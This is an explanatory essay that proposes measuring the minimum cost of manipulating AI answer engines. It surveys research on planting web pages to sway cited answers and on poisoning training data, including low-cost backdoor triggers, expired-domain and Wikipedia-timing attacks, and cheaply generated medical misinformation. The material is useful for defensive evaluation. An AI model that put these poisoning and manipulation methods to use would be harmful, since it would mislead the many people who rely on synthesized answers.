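# Measuring and reporting the cost of manipulating AI answers

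## How answer engines form answers and how their resistance is usually scored

An answer engine is an AI system, such as ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, that answers a question in its own words, usually from web pages it has just retrieved and cites. Researchers also call these systems generative search engines, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses the two names interchangeably. The pages come from the open web, as does much of the text the underlying model was trained on. Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore try to change the answers, and some people sell this as a service. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to post articles about a research technique the researchers had made up. Within an hour, one Chinese engine had cited an article and repeated its invented details.

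That price is a single observation from one vendor, on one topic and one engine. A developer or regulator would want a more general figure, the cost of manipulation, which is the least a specified adversary must spend to change a specified answer with at least a specified probability. Researchers seldom report this figure and usually report how often attacks succeed, which is easier to measure but less informative for a defender.

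### From a question to a cited answer

An answer engine is built around a large language model, a program whose developer has adjusted its numerical weights over a very large body of text until it predicts text well. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it mostly keeps associations, such as that a certain company sells broadband or that reviewers complain about its routers. These associations stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and they are enough to answer many questions. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, so not every answer uses a search. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet to ChatGPT's programming interface every day for 90 days with search switched on, and 30.8% of the answers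 had no citations.

When the engine does search, it first rewrites the question. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. There, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce one search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The user's location can also change the searches.

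Outsiders rarely see these rewritten queries. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered them from the data stream behind ChatGPT's web interface for 80 questions, each asked 20 times. No search in the 1,600 runs with GPT-5.5 Instant repeated the user's wording, and about 70% of the runs on Chinese questions used only English searches. Someone who plants a page therefore has to guess which search terms the engine will use.

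The searches go to an index, a catalogue of pages that a crawler has already collected. Google's AI features use the ordinary Search index, and a page outside that index cannot appear in them. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design as two passes. A fast pass gathers candidates by simple signals such as shared keywords. A slower pass scores how close each candidate's meaning is to the query's and selects the top few pages. It can do this, for instance, by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring the angle between them.

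Jiang and colleagues counted how many candidate pages an answer engine retrieves and how many it cites. On average, a run of GPT-5.5 Instant issued 1.45 searches, retrieved about 23 candidates and cited 6.5. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which they could test on only 30 questions, issued 11.8 searches and retrieved about 74 candidates but cited only 7.8, so each candidate was less likely to be cited.

Software then puts the user's question and text from the selected pages into the model's context, which is the input the model processes before it writes. The model composes an answer from that input and from associations it learned in training, and the engine attaches links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

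A planted page can fail at several points. The engine may retrieve it (exposure) without citing it (citation), or cite it without repeating its claim (adoption). *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates the last two because a cited page may contribute a great deal to the answer or almost nothing. Adoption can also happen without a citation. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions, every page that ChatGPT cited had come from its own search, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. ChatGPT also included brands learned in training in its searches, so its training affected which pages it retrieved. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and the 46% figure may well differ for larger models.

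### Two places where planted text can enter

Training-data poisoning means planting text so that it enters a model's training data and changes what the model later says. Retrieval manipulation means planting or altering web text so that an answer engine retrieves it and uses it in an answer. People often call both "poisoning", and one web page could in principle do both, since Google tells site owners that its generative models learn patterns from publicly accessible pages and also ground their responses in them. Anyone estimating a cost needs separate names for the two because they operate on different timescales.

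Text planted for training has no effect until a developer collects it, keeps it through filtering, trains on it and releases the resulting model, and the person who planted it doesn't control when any of this happens. Once the text has shaped a model, the effect can last as long as that model stays in service, even if the original page is deleted. It could affect many answers because the engine uses the model's weights for every answer, including those it gives without searching. But the planted text competes with everything else the model learned about the subject.

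Retrieved pages affect answers sooner. Liu and colleagues published test articles and questioned ten engines about them daily. ByteDance's Doubao cited their article on an invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT's citations built up between the third and fifth days. After eleven days, they deleted the articles. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles for the remaining four days of the test. A page can also be cited less over time even if nobody changes it. Chen and Koudas measured how often ChatGPT cited each page of a website and found that 40% of the variation between pages carried over after two weeks, and only 14% after ten.

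A page can affect the answer to any question whose searches retrieve it, including questions its author didn't have in mind. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which a single planted Reddit comment could affect answers to a cluster of related questions.

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of writing and placing web content so that answer engines cite or repeat it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and Wen and colleagues hold that promoting a merchant's products this way is not inherently harmful. But the same methods also work for clients whose claims are false. The price a client pays is a poor guide to the results. Google dismisses many of the recommended "hacks" as ineffective. It has an interest in doing so because they target its rankings, but Chen and Koudas's data partly support the claim. Pages with a block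 of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations in a comparison across websites, but no significant advantage over other pages of the same website.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Security researchers usually score resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts under fixed test conditions that produce the attacker's intended output. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacks pursue, and what resources and information the attacker has. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability well. Otherwise, in their analogy, it is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

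The number of attempts allowed is one of those conditions, and the score doesn't show how many of them were needed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. One model complies with the first request, while another refuses nine times and complies with the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts records 100% attack success for both.

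The same happens in less extreme cases. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)^10. This is almost 100% for a system with p = 0.9 and 99.4% for one with p = 0.4, although the attacker needs an average of 1.1 tries to succeed against the first system and 2.5 against the second.

Planted web text also makes "attempt" ambiguous, because the word can mean the article or the question put to the engine. Each try at a jailbreak takes another message. A person who plants text pays for an account and an article and may wait several days, but other people's questions then test the article repeatedly at no further charge. A tester who publishes one article and asks the engine about it a hundred times could report the same 40% success rate as one who publishes a hundred articles and asks once after each, despite spending far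 less.

### Effort as a measure of security

Cryptographers have long measured security by the work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break a system. The US standards agency NIST expresses a cipher's strength in bits, where S bits means that breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations, or about 3.4 × 10^38 at 128 bits. A designer can use this number to judge whether a particular opponent could carry out the attack, which depends on the opponent as much as on the system. For example, a password of four lower-case letters has 26^4 = 456,976 possible values. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

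Ehghaghi and colleagues applied the idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of its targets. Against one 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had any safety training, three attack methods all reached a 100% success rate within ten steps, but they needed between 9.2 trillion and 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50%. A rational adversary would choose the method that needs the fewest operations, so the lowest figure describes the model's resistance.

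Operations are the wrong unit for measuring the cost of planting web text. The count includes running the target model, which the operator of a public answer engine pays for, but omits the attacker's accounts, labour and waiting time.

The proposal is to publish the cost of changing an answer alongside the attack success rate. Whoever publishes the cost would specify the question, the change in the answer, the adversary's starting position (for instance, ordinary accounts and no access to the engine's internals) and the probability that counts as success, then give the lowest known cost of achieving that change with that probability. Unlike four-letter passwords, the ways of writing and placing a page can't all be listed, so testers can report only the cheapest attack they found, and a cleverer attacker may spend less.

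The price of manipulation is especially informative for answer engines because one payment can reach many people. A planted page can change what strangers read, whereas a successful jailbreak puts bad output on the attacker's own screen. Wen and colleagues call this concentrated influence, because a synthesized answer has already merged its sources into one text, while someone looking at a ranked list can compare several sources and see which entries are advertisements. They cite a 2025 AP-NORC poll in which 60% of 1,437 American adults reported using AI to find information at least some of the time.

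People who ask an answer engine the same question do not all get the same answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compared Google Search with AI Overviews and Gemini, found that the generative systems were less consistent than traditional search when a query was repeated. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, 44.5% of the candidate pages for GPT-5.5 Instant appeared in only one of the 20 runs on a question. A planted page will therefore reach only a fraction of the people who ask, and its cost is hard to interpret without knowing that fraction.

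## Deciding exactly what is to be priced

Suppose someone wants answer engines to say that the Westhaven Maritime Museum, an invented museum with free entry, charges $12 for admission. The price of achieving this depends on who is paying, how visitors word the question, how many of them must get the false answer, and for how long. A tester who leaves any of these unspecified can report very different prices from the same measurements.

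### The definition

For a question q, a target answer a, a class of adversary A, a success threshold τ and a period t, the cost of manipulation is

C(q, a, A, τ, t) = min c(s), over every method s open to A for which P(a | q, s, t) ≥ τ.

A method s is a whole plan, such as opening three accounts and posting six comments over two weeks, and c(s) is everything the adversary spends on it. P(a | q, s, t) is the probability that a person who asks q during the period t receives the answer a, given that the adversary has carried out s. If this probability doesn't reach τ under any method, the cost is infinite.

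Ehghaghi and colleagues use an operation count of the same form for jailbreaks. It too is infinite if an attack never reaches the threshold within the allowed number of queries. They calculate it separately for each attack, whereas the formula above also takes the minimum over attacks.

Testers need to know how the engine answered before the attack. If it already tells 30% of visitors that the museum charges, the cost of reaching a threshold of 25% is zero. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by asking ten engines about each invented topic before publishing anything. They required that fewer than 5% of the engines, which in this case means none, give a specific fact about it.

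P can also mix two kinds of chance. One campaign might change every answer when it works, but work only half the time because moderators often delete the posts. Another might always stay up but change only half of the answers. Both have P = 0.5, but the first attacker can try again and will need two campaigns on average to give every visitor the false answer. The second may gain little by repeating the campaign. A report is clearer if it uses τ for the share of answers changed and states separately how often a campaign achieves that share.

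### One wording or many

Putting a single fixed question to several engines hundreds of times allows an exact comparison, but few visitors will type that exact question, and the attacker wants to reach them whichever wording they use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, therefore used 176 questions in 11 groups, each built around one need, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription. They generated the planted text from 80% of a group's questions and held back the rest to test whether it also worked on unfamiliar wordings. *DiscourseFlip* (2026) covers a wider network of related questions on one subject and counts how many answers shift toward the attacker's side per planted document.

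An average cost for a class of questions can hide the ones that are easy to manipulate. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, showed how large the gap can be for image classifiers. Under one common defence, a standard attack succeeded on 36.82% of images. They also mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones near the border between two classes, and then tried to make the trained model return the original label by making equally small changes to those images. This worked for 91.10% of the images whose false label the model had learned. The second figure doesn't correct the first, because it covers only images selected for their weakness. But attackers can also select weak targets. Someone who wants to damage a company's reputation can target whichever question about it is cheapest to change, so a figure for a class of questions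 should come with the figure for the cheapest question in it.

### What counts as success

Exposure is the weakest event a tester could choose. It means only that the engine has retrieved the planted text, and nobody has read anything false yet. Exposure helps to locate where an attack fails, but outsiders usually can't observe it in a commercial engine.

Citations are easy to detect automatically, and a marketer who wants visits to a page would pay for them. But an engine can cite a page while contradicting it.

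Adoption is closer to the harm, because the visitor reads the claim itself. Testers often check for adoption by searching the answer for a marker, a distinctive invented phrase or number from the planted text. But a search for the marker "$12" would also count an answer that mentions posts about a $12 charge and then correctly explains that entry is free. Adoption should therefore mean that the engine presents the claim as true, and a person or a program has to read the answer to decide whether it does.

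A reversed conclusion is a stricter test because the engine must drop its old answer as well as state the new one. The difference matters most for recommendations. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a made-up Austin restaurant joined the recommended list, while Matt's El Rancho, a real restaurant, kept its place. That result would satisfy an owner who wanted publicity, but not one who wanted a competitor removed.

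The choice among these events can reverse a ranking. Imagine that testers plant posts about the museum's supposed charge and measure two engines, Alder and Birch. The engines and figures are invented, and the figures are percentages of answers.

| Planted posts | Alder cites a post | Alder asserts the charge | Birch cites a post | Birch asserts the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
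| 2 | 55 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 75 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| 10 | 85 | 34 | 60 | 52 |
| 20 | 95 | 55 | 80 | 70 |

This example sets τ at 50% and assumes that these are the only methods available. If success means citation, Alder's cost is 2 posts and Birch's is 10, so Birch looks five times as hard to manipulate. If success means adoption, Alder's cost is 20 posts and Birch's is still 10, so Alder looks twice as hard to manipulate. The ranking reverses because Alder cites posts freely but checks them against the museum's own site before repeating them, while Birch cites few posts and repeats most of those it cites.

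Real systems show a milder version of this. Zhang and colleagues tested STORM and Co-STORM, two open-source agents that search the web and write cited reports. When one frequently retrieved page was altered, Co-STORM cited it more often than STORM did (60.6% of reports against 55.2%) but named the promoted product or business less often (30.7% against 37.1%). The gaps between the two systems are small. Grok and Doubao also change places in Liu and colleagues' live tests, but some of those gaps are small too, and the two systems' margins of error overlap. For a factual question such as the museum's, adoption is the better main measure because visitors act on what the answer states, though citation rates can be reported beside it.

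### How long the change lasts, and who pays for it

Someone spreading a false polling location needs the answer to change for a day, while a supplement seller needs it to change for months and must pay to replace posts that disappear. A screenshot of one changed answer doesn't show how long the change lasts or how likely it is.

Measuring an attack's success over a fixed period removes the need for a separate rule about attacks that are soon detected. If the engine gives the false answer for two days of a 30-day period, and people ask the question equally often every day, at most 2/30 of the answers (6.7%) are false. With a threshold of 50% false answers, the attack fails over the month but may succeed over a single day. This only works if the test includes whatever would remove the text in practice. Zhang and colleagues inserted their text into the search results on the way to the agent,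 so that nothing false reached the public web. Moderators therefore could not delete it, and the results leave out the cost of replacing deleted posts.

The period must also be long enough for the AI service to fetch the altered text. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about pages on their own sites, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service gave updated answers from about 30 minutes on, but Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more because they were reusing stored copies. In a six-hour test, those two services would have seemed resistant to the altered text when they had not yet fetched it.

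The adversary class determines which methods count toward the minimum cost. Liu and colleagues distinguish a publisher who registers accounts and posts by hand from one who also uses commercial tools to age accounts, coordinate posts and fake engagement. The second publisher can do everything the first can at the same price, so its cost is never higher. A company or a state may have further methods and may already own what others must buy. A newspaper, for example, can publish on its own well-known site for almost nothing. The description of an adversary therefore has to include its existing assets.

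The lone user with ordinary accounts is a sensible first case because almost anyone can be one, but the resulting figure isn't a conservative estimate for stronger adversaries. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) proves a similar point about leaderboards that rank competitors by wins and losses. Its guarantees include an allowance for each tampered record. If an attacker can watch genuine results arrive and turn losses into wins, that allowance must be at least twice as large as for an attacker who only inserts forged wins.

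### Why a test gives only an upper bound

The cost of any method that works is an upper limit on the minimum cost over all methods. If ten posts bring the false museum charge to the threshold, the minimum is at most ten posts, and someone may later do it with three. Liu and colleagues changed one answer on an invented topic with a $14 purchase, so that change cost at most $14. But a single answer cannot show that the probability reached any particular threshold, so $14 is not an upper limit on the cost of reaching one.

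Failed attacks are much weaker evidence of a lower limit on the cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried the same three methods on their 8-billion-parameter model after its first round of safety training. They recorded an infinite cost for two of the methods, which never reached 50% success within ten steps. The third, which rewrites requests using stock templates, reached 50% after 52.4 trillion operations. Anyone who had tried only the first two would have reported an infinite cost for a model that a simple method could break.

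Researchers who attack image classifiers have worked with this problem for years. They want to know how many images a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change, but checking every permitted change is computationally intractable. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that an attack gives an upper bound on that number, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness "a negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

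Defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which attacks broke 12 recent defences for language models with success rates above 90%, although the defences' original tests had reported rates near zero. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence against planted documents that failed once the attacker had read its specification.

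A failed attack is more informative if the tester can show that the attack can succeed against a weak defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a known weakness into the defence and running the same attack again. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure against the original defence is not evidence that the defence is strong. A tester with an open-source answer engine could similarly make a copy that repeats anything from one chosen site and check whether the attack exploits that weakness.

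A true lower bound needs a proof that covers every permitted method. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for a system that retrieves K passages, at most ε of them planted by an attacker. The system considers combinations of n passages and finds a representation close to more than half of the combinations. The proof requires that most combinations contain no planted passage. Ten passages, for example, form 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean.

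When the condition holds, the theorem limits how far the combined text can move in a space that represents meaning, but not how far the answer can change, and it gives no price. Tan and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that planting too many passages would be prohibitively expensive, so the guarantee depends on the quantity that a manipulation cost should measure. For public answer engines, the defensible statement is therefore "at most ten posts", with a list of the methods that failed and how much the testers spent on each. Determining how closely the tests have located even that upper bound requires statistical estimation.

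### Separating manipulation from legitimate influence

The formula gives a price for any change in an answer, including changes nobody would object to. Suppose the museum really introduces a $12 charge and pays an agency to get the engines' answers updated. The payment, the posts and the target answer could all be the same as in the attack, so payment can't be what makes an influence illegitimate. Intent isn't a practical test either because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a page alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from regular marketing or a paid campaign to influence AI answers.

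Checking whether each planted statement is true is not enough, because true statements can lead a model to a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful fragments about six news events in a simulated social-media feed to suggest rumours that no fragment established. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of 14 models accepted the suggested claim more than 65% of the time. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

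Research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond to automated decisions about them, offers a better criterion. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), the classical theory defines manipulation as changing what the system observes without changing the correct label. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes such gaming from genuine improvement by what a person's action causes. For example, a hotel that renovates its rooms and describes them online changes both the facts and the evidence, while one that only writes new descriptions changes just the evidence.

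A truthful correction is a third possibility, in which the fact has already changed and the new text updates the evidence to match. For answer engines, then, the test should be whether the available evidence as a whole supports the target answer. The paid announcement of a real museum charge passes this test, but a misleading arrangement of true statements doesn't. Testers can make this judgment before they begin and publish their reasons.

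Honest marketing is still hard to distinguish from manipulation because "the best router for a small flat" has no agreed answer. A manufacturer may publish accurate test results and deserve to rise in the recommendations. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by promoting invented businesses and products, which cannot deserve a recommendation. Such a test measures how easily a product with no real evidence behind it can get into AI answers. It doesn't show that real companies have manipulated the answers in which their products appear.

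When a question concerns an invented subject, the engine has no other text to weigh against the planted text. Supplying an answer where none exists is a different task from overturning a well-documented fact, and Liu and colleagues' markers appeared far more often for an invented concept than for a much-discussed opinion topic. The formula applies to both cases, but an average of the two costs would describe neither, so researchers should report each cost with the amount of prior coverage of its question.

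Good coverage also doesn't guarantee safety once false text has reached the model. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% when the testers gave it misleading text. A live engine may do better if accurate pages displace the planted one or appear beside it. In that case, much of the protection comes from retrieval.

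### The engine that ignores all new evidence

The main objection to the measure is that an engine could get a perfect score by never changing its answers. Planted posts would have no effect on it, so its cost of manipulation would be infinite, but it would also keep saying that the museum was free years after the museum began to charge. Tan and colleagues address the problem by minimising attack success only among systems whose accuracy stays above a chosen floor. This rules out blanket refusals, but an engine with old information can still pass easily if most of the test questions concern facts that haven't changed.

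A better safeguard is to also report the least that an honest party must spend to get a true correction adopted, using the same threshold, period and kind of question. A good engine makes false changes expensive and true ones cheap. Laboratory researchers already test both kinds of change. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) scores models on using correct retrieved text as well as on resisting text that contradicts the right answer. *When Context Misleads* reports that some methods recovered more correct answers when the supplied text was misleading but substantially reduced accuracy when it was right. Removing user-written pages from retrieval involves a similar trade-off because it also discards honest contributions.

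True corrections sometimes fail to change AI answers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, asked five models 59 questions about passages of EU law that the authorities had corrected. The models had no documents to consult. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 45% gave the erroneous one. Gracia then showed the models both versions side by side, and they chose the corrected text 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest in 65%.

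The experiment is small, and an AI model made nearly all of the judgments about the answers. Still, it suggests that a true correction can succeed at low cost if it comes with the right information. But anyone can put a date and a correction label on a false text, so an engine that relied on the label alone would lower the cost of manipulating its answers as well as the cost of correcting them. The engine would have to check the label against a source that an attacker cannot easily write to, such as the EU's Official Journal.

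The paired test should therefore use a true correction with support that the engine could find, such as a new price on the museum's own site, and a similar false correction without that support. If two unknown accounts posted the corrections and no other evidence existed, no engine could reasonably tell which was true. The two costs would come out about equal, and we would learn nothing about the engine's judgment by comparing them. Testers can also publish true corrections on the live web without misleading anyone, which makes that half of the measurement easier to repeat.

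The pairing also exposes slow updating. An engine that keeps an old copy of a page for a day will resist false edits during that day, but it will also miss true ones. Answers can stay outdated even after the engine fetches the new version, as about 60% of the follow-up answers from OpenAI's service did in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

The cost of the false change and the cost of the true one are better published separately than as a ratio, which hides the size of each. An engine that accepts a false change after 2 posts and a true one after 1 has the same ratio as an engine that needs 200 and 100, although the first is far easier to corrupt and the second far harder to correct. The ratio is also undefined for an engine that never changes its answer, because both costs are infinite.

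## The cost of changing answers through training data

Someone who wants AI systems to say falsely that the Westhaven museum charges $12 could target a model's training data instead of the pages an engine retrieves. They would have to get the false text into a training set, and in large enough amounts to change what the model says. Researchers estimated the cost of getting text into a training set before they knew much about how much text was needed, so the best-known dollar figures cover only part of an attack.

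### Buying a place in a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could alter training data, as hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning had assumed. They first examined datasets of captioned images, which publishers usually release as a list of web addresses and captions, so that each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of the first and 0.10% of the second.

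To test whether so small a share matters, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The domains hosting those images would have cost $1,000 in total. They then trained an image-recognition model on the altered copy, and in 60% of cases it gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted. This is close to a complete cost of manipulation because it includes a specified change, a success rate and a price of at most $1,000 plus labour. But it applies to an image model, and the price may no longer hold because, after the researchers' warning, six of the ten datasets they had studied adopted checks that reveal altered files.

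Their other attack targeted text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and any vandalism present when a page is copied stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when a page would be copied. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite their conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so they calculated that Wikipedia edits alone could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data.

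### From a share of the data to a changed model

Zhang, Rando and colleagues then tested a smaller share, 0.1%. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the attacker's share was 100 million tokens. After this first stage, called pretraining, they trained the models further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, as developers do to turn a raw model into an assistant.

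Three of their four attacks planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or state a falsehood such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, whoever asked. For each of 100 such comparisons, the researchers wrote 50 questions, planted conversations based on 40 of them and kept 10 for testing. They counted an attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers after the further training.

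Of the four, this attack comes closest to changing an answer engine's answers. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or about 7.5 billion English words. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also found an effect at 0.001%, a hundredth of that amount, but only for a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. They didn't test whether the lower rate could change a model's beliefs.

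In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. They report, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that one million tokens of vaccine misinformation among 100 billion led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. They generated the 2,000 articles containing those million tokens for $5. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the corruption.

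The $5 covered writing the articles, but not publishing them or getting them past a developer's filters, because the researchers put the text straight into the dataset. The result is also an average over many prompts, so a small rise doesn't show that any particular question reached a success threshold. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, and ordinary patients might not write them.

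Alber and colleagues also estimated the price of a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to the passage quoted by TechSpot, it would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles needed for the model trained on 100 billion tokens, and LLaMA 2's training data is also 20 times as large. The estimate therefore assumes that an attacker has to supply a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number of articles were enough, 2,000 would do for both models and the price would stay at $5.

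### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that possibility for the gibberish backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

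Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, so random text scores high. An increase of 50 meant the output was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model gave it no visible protection.

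The researchers tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this attack could be well below 250. The training curves in Anthropic's summary of the work suggest this for the larger models. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter runs, the trigger began to work after the model had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and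 they didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Why 250 documents is not the price of a changed answer

The gibberish backdoor works only when a prompt contains the trigger phrase, which a visitor asking whether the Westhaven museum charges for admission wouldn't type. Even with the trigger, the model would produce gibberish, not the answer "$12". Souly and colleagues' result therefore sets no upper limit on the cost of changing an ordinary answer, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

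Changing an answer about a real fact may take more planted documents as the training set grows, because the false claim may have to compete with more accurate text. A museum's admission policy, for example, appears on its own site, in guidebooks and in reviews, and a larger training set will probably contain more of these. An invented trigger appears nowhere else in the training set, so added clean text doesn't contradict it.

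*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) comes closer to measuring this competition. The researchers studied continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on newly collected text. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts, each paired with a believable falsehood, such as Marseille being the capital of France. The new training text consisted entirely of statements about these facts in various styles, and the researchers varied how many of the statements were false.

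When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% for every model size when at least 90% were. When all the statements were false, a shift in the models' answers was visible after about 100,000 tokens, or only about 1,900 tokens per fact.

These runs don't separate the effect of the number of false statements from that of their share, because the total stayed the same and both rose together. Still, a rough comparison between runs suggests that true statements offered some protection. The researchers' figures imply 100 tokens per training step, so a full run of 12,000 steps covers about 1.2 million tokens. A model in the 10% condition would have been trained on about 120,000 tokens of falsehoods. That is more than the amount that visibly shifted the models trained on falsehoods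 alone, but the model in the 10% condition gave few false answers.

Better-known facts aren't always better protected, however. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones, and one of their models learned to call a hockey puck a ball. Their training text was also far more concentrated than a real update, in which most pages would be unrelated to the targeted fact, so 1,900 tokens per fact can't serve as a general estimate of how much text is needed to change an answer.

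### When the share does matter

An attacker may instead want to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The relative increase was approximately Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text and C and a are constants fitted to the results. For this kind of damage, the attacker does need more poison for a larger training set, since ten times as much clean text requires ten times as much poison to keep ε the same.

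The exponent a was surprisingly not a whole number. Training adjusts a model's weights to minimize its error on clean data, and a small amount of poison shifts those weights by a distance proportional to ε. If the error varies smoothly, its slope is zero at the minimum, so a small shift raises the error by roughly the square of the distance. Damage should therefore grow as ε², and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove this for any suitably smooth training objective, so a fractional exponent means that one of the smoothness assumptions fails.

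Their explanation is that some useful information is in rare, extreme examples, so a learning method that limits the influence of such examples keeps out poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, which produces the fractional power. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, the exponent depends on a number q that describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q if there are far more data points than parameters.

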